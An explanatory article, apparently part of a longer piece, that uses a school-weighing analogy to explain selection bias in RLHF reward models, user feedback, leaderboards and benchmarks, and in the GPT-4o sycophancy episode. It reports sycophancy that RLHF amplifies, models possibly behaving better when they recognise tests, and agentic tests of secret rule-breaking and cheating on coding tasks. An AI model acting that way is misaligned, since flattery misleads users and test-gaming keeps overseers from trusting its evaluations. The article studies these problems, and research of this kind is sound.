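For many decisions, the school doesn't need a single estimate of the rate. Manski recommends choosing the option with the smallest "maximum regret", where regret is how much worse the result is than the best choice in hindsight. Suppose the school accepts the range of −1 to 3 kg for the gap, so that between 4.2% and 9.0% of children at 140 cm weigh more than 45 kg. If an unused appointment with the dietitian is as bad as a missing one, the school should book enough for 6.6%, the middle of the range. If a missing appointment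 is three times as bad, it should book enough for

(3 × 9.0% + 4.2%) / 4 = 7.8%.

The true figure in the invented school is 7.7%. The two figures are so close partly by luck, but with the uncorrected model the school would have booked for only 5.1%.

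## Where does the same problem arise in language models?

The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT also fit models to data from people who chose to take part. Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of documents to continue text. They then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn it into an assistant. People compare two answers to the same question and say which is better, and developers fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model scores any answer, and further training makes the language model more likely to write answers that score well.

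| At the school | In RLHF |
|---|---|
| A child's height | A question and an answer |
| The child's weight | How good people find the answer |
| Children who opted in | People who rate answers |
| Held-out children | Held-out ratings from the same people |
| All the children in the school | Everyone who will use the chatbot |
| The teacher's line | The reward model |

The raters may be paid workers who took the job or users who clicked a button. The usual reward model assumes that their choices depend only on the difference between two scores:

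chance that answer A beats answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Its held-out accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the answer people preferred also has the higher score.

### A taste that all the raters share

Suppose a user asks a question that contains a mistake. One answer corrects the mistake and another goes along with it. Of all users, 60% would prefer the correction, but only 45% of the raters do. The reward model learns to score the agreeable answer higher by ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20, which matches the raters' preferences exactly. On held-out ratings, it picks the answer the rater preferred 55% of the time. A reward model that scored the correction higher would match what most users prefer but only 45% of the held-out ratings, so the developer would reject it, just as the teacher would reject the true line.

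Held-out testing likewise fails to detect a reward model's bias toward long or neatly formatted answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The better answer is sympathetic and also uses bullet points. A reward model that prefers it because of the bullet points is still scored as correct on this pair.

Checking raters against each other can expose a careless rater, but it does little to reveal a taste they all share, because a shared taste makes them agree more. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about raters who work under strain, since the same conditions can shift all their judgements together. It also cites an earlier analysis of human preference data that found people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

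At the school, the error stays the same size when the teacher uses the line. In RLHF it can grow, because the language model trains on the scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. In the idealised version of the training,

new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(β × score),

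where β is the strength of the training. Suppose the language model originally agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeable answers score 0.20 higher than corrections. With β = 5 it agrees 41% of the time, with β = 10 it agrees 65% of the time, and with β = 20 it agrees 93% of the time. All this comes from raters who were split 55 to 45.

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write several answers and show the user the highest-scoring one. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of agreeing with the user's mistake, the chance that at least one of eight answers does so is 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%. If agreeable answers always score higher, even slightly, the user will see one about 83% of the time.

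Shapira and colleagues measured how common such differences are by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. So stronger training on the scores isn't always harmful, and a developer can predict the direction of the change by measuring the difference first. The 30% to 40% figure applies to questions designed to elicit agreement, not to ordinary conversations.

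Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone whose question contains a mistake will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, clicks from a chatbot's users are riskier training data than ratings from people who did not write the question.

### Does held-out accuracy predict the trained model's behaviour?

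*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that held-out accuracy alone cannot guarantee good results, because training pushes the model toward answers that may be unlike any the raters saw. Several experiments have measured how well held-out accuracy predicts the results of training.

Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. On three standard tests, their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers then used each reward model to train a copy of the same language model. Reward scores rose steadily in both runs, but one copy improved on independent tests and the other collapsed. On one of the standard tests, the reward model behind the collapse gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other.

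Across all the reward models tested, the correlation between accuracy and the trained model's performance was only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the test. When a choice counted as correct only if the reasons were sound too, the correlation was above 0.92. Another AI model judged whether the reasons were sound. Both results come from a handful of reward models, whose accuracies on one test all lay between 73% and 76%. A range that narrow makes any correlation with accuracy hard to detect.

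Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used 13 reward models of more varied quality to train four small language models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They explain this by showing that accuracy counts all errors equally, although their effects differ. Misjudging an answer that the language model would almost never write has little effect. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, because it stops the language model from settling on that answer. An accuracy measure that allowed for these differences usually predicted improvement better, but still poorly. The researchers used another reward model as the standard of truth, so any bias it shared with the 13 would not show up as an error.

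Accuracy is still useful for ruling out bad reward models. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), low-scoring reward models produced worse language models, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good results. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and the language model were trained on different questions. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test of individual users' preferences predicts results considerably better than other tests.

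### Users who click

Most chatbots let users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and few bother. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that those who do are mostly delighted or, more often, annoyed. They cite a system, described in an earlier filing of their own, for which 34% of the feedback was positive although they estimated that 83% of the answers were satisfactory. If nothing else differed, dissatisfied users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to click as satisfied ones:

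83 / (83 + 9.5 × 17) ≈ 34%.

As with the two schools with the same spreadsheet, an operator can't tell from the clicks alone whether this happened. In simulations with different degrees of selection, Morandi and Viswanathan found that the raw share of positive clicks was 25 to 43 percentage points off. Their correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they supplied rough information about how readily people click. Without it, the error was 22 to 33 points. They say that an operator can get this information from the feedback itself. But the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on the quality of the answers as well as on who clicks, so the operator would still have to assume something about the users who don't click.

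This selection makes a chatbot look worse than it is. Whether training on clicks also makes it worse depends on which answers people reward. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which the chatbot Claude might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Distorted beliefs were the most common risk, but fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they studied had a severe risk of this kind. In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of rated conversations with such a risk also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers warn that a change in who gives feedback could explain the rise.

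User feedback can also contain information that is hard to get elsewhere. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise their answers with and without users' comments. The comments helped the models fix the problems users had raised. But when a model needed a comment to fix a problem, AI judges often preferred the revision that left it unfixed. A developer who replaces users with AI judges to avoid user bias may therefore lose some of what users know.

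### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals that rewarded the model during training. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the clicks probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable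 answers.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests that could delay a release measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

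It is hard to tell how much of this was due to feedback from volunteers, because OpenAI described its assessment as early and did not report a comparison of versions trained with and without the clicks. It also did not report whether people who click differ from other users. In its A/B tests, OpenAI looks at clicks and side-by-side choices, which come from people who respond, but also at usage patterns, which cover everyone in the test. If users who gave no feedback also liked the new version, collecting feedback from them would not have prevented the mistake.

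The larger problem was probably what OpenAI measured. A user can enjoy a flattering answer and still be worse off for it. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first statement, in which it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The equivalent at the school would be scales that read too low for every child, an error that a random sample would not correct.

The company recognised the problem within two days of releasing the update to everyone. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy, give testers' doubts more weight and let behaviour problems block a release. It also plans to let some users opt in to trying new versions early. This could catch faults that volunteers dislike, but a fault they enjoy could again go unnoticed.

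### Votes and hand-picked questions

Public leaderboards also depend on volunteers. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The visitors decide whether to come, what to ask and whether to vote. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one writes longer answers and wins 60% of the votes for that reason. On the chess-style scale that such leaderboards use, it ranks about

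400 × log₁₀(60/40) ≈ 70 points

higher. As with the vaccination surveys, collecting more votes would not correct this.

In their August 2024 analysis *Does style matter?*, the leaderboard's operators tried to separate style from substance. Adding length to the statistical model can remove the advantage of long answers, much as adding club membership corrects the teacher's line. But if some answers are longer because they explain more, this also removes credit they deserve. It doesn't correct for differences between voters and other users in the substance they prefer.

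Some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are built from questions that models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, excluded any question that leading models could answer. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that contributors made over 70,000 attempts, that about 13,000 questions stumped the models and that 2,500 made it into the exam. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). These scores were low by design, so they don't show how often the models failed expert questions in general. The exam is a better measure of progress after its release. Google's Gemini 3 later scored 48.4%, according to Live Science.

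*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied a similar filter to easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, to test whether models get simple things right every time. Its 544 questions come in families of four close variants, each developed from a seed question. A seed qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and reviewers agreed that the question was simple, that ordinary people could solve it and that a failure would look absurd.

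Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text.

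The filter probably makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions. Suppose a model fails 1% of all simple questions, and the ones it fails are three times as likely to enter the exam. Its measured failure rate is then

(3 × 1) / (3 × 1 + 99) ≈ 2.9%,

which is within the range for the best five. The filter also favours questions that a model gets right on some tries and wrong on others, and these are the questions that widen the gap between occasional and consistent success. None of this matters much for finding weaknesses, which is what the exam is for. Google has also opened a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find more tasks that trip up leading models, as Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports. The winning tasks will be useful for the same purpose, but nobody should read a failure rate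 from them.

### When good results don't carry over

A test can also mislead because it is too similar to the training data. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether stories about AI influence how an AI behaves. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. One was trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, another on the same number in which they behave badly, and the third on neither. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between the initial training on text and the later reinforcement learning. All three versions then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

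| Type of test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about fictional AI systems | Good stories best, no stories next, bad stories worst |
| Chat | Good and bad stories mostly similar, and both at least as good as no stories |
| Agentic tasks, in which the model takes actions | No significant difference on average |

Some of the multiple-choice questions were starting points for the training documents, so these tests closely resembled the training. The effect was smaller on questions from a textbook. In the agentic tests, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems, good stories made no clear difference. Anyone who had looked only at the multiple-choice results would have concluded that good stories make a model safer.

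Such training does sometimes carry over. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents that discuss the rules it should follow, then on examples of good behaviour, and substantially reduced its misbehaviour in agentic tasks. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good behaviour in realistic scenarios and found improvements well beyond the areas they had trained on. Developers still have to test each method on the kind of task they care about.

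### Where the comparison with the school fails

A chatbot's users change what they ask as they get used to it, whereas a school's model for predicting children's weight doesn't change how much they weigh. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. Even a random sample of the previous year's conversations would have contained too few of these conversations.

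Unlike a child being weighed, a language model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. The midtraining researchers say that their documents might have made models better at noticing tests instead of better behaved, and they did not control for this. Choosing test questions at random doesn't solve the problem if the model can tell that they are test questions. Making tests look like ordinary use helps. For one of its chat tests, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had the model write the next reply. But the company had picked conversations that tended to produce deception, so the results don't show how often the model deceives people in general.

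The scales also give the school the right weight for every child it weighs. A language model's answers may have no such trusted labels, because people may disagree about which of two answers is better or find the question too hard to judge. Some researchers therefore try to train models without them. They may train on easy questions with known answers and hope that the training carries over to hard ones. Or they may use no labels and look for a pattern inside the model that behaves as truth should, for example by giving opposite scores to "yes" and "no" as answers to the same question.

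Truth is not the only thing that can produce such a pattern. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested these methods on problems for which they did have the answers:

- **Distracting features.** When the researchers added sycophancy or unusual punctuation to solutions of maths problems, unrelated to whether they were correct, the methods did worse. On political statements, most methods picked up the political leaning instead of the truth.
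- **Lopsided data.** Methods that learned without labels did poorly at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones, even when half the examples were malicious, partly because they picked up the length of the answer. They often did worse still when nearly all the examples were safe.
- **Questions with no agreed answer.** The methods were often as confident about political opinions as about mathematics. One ended up labelling every liberal answer correct.

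Combining several methods sometimes helped, but no method was reliable on all three problems. Canavan and colleagues could see these failures only because they had kept the right answers. Someone using such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice would have no answers to check against, and might learn that the method didn't work only after a disaster. The researchers recommend trying new methods first on datasets that have known answers and the same difficulties. A method that fails on those datasets is unlikely to be safe where nobody can check it, though one that passes could still fail for a reason the datasets don't include.
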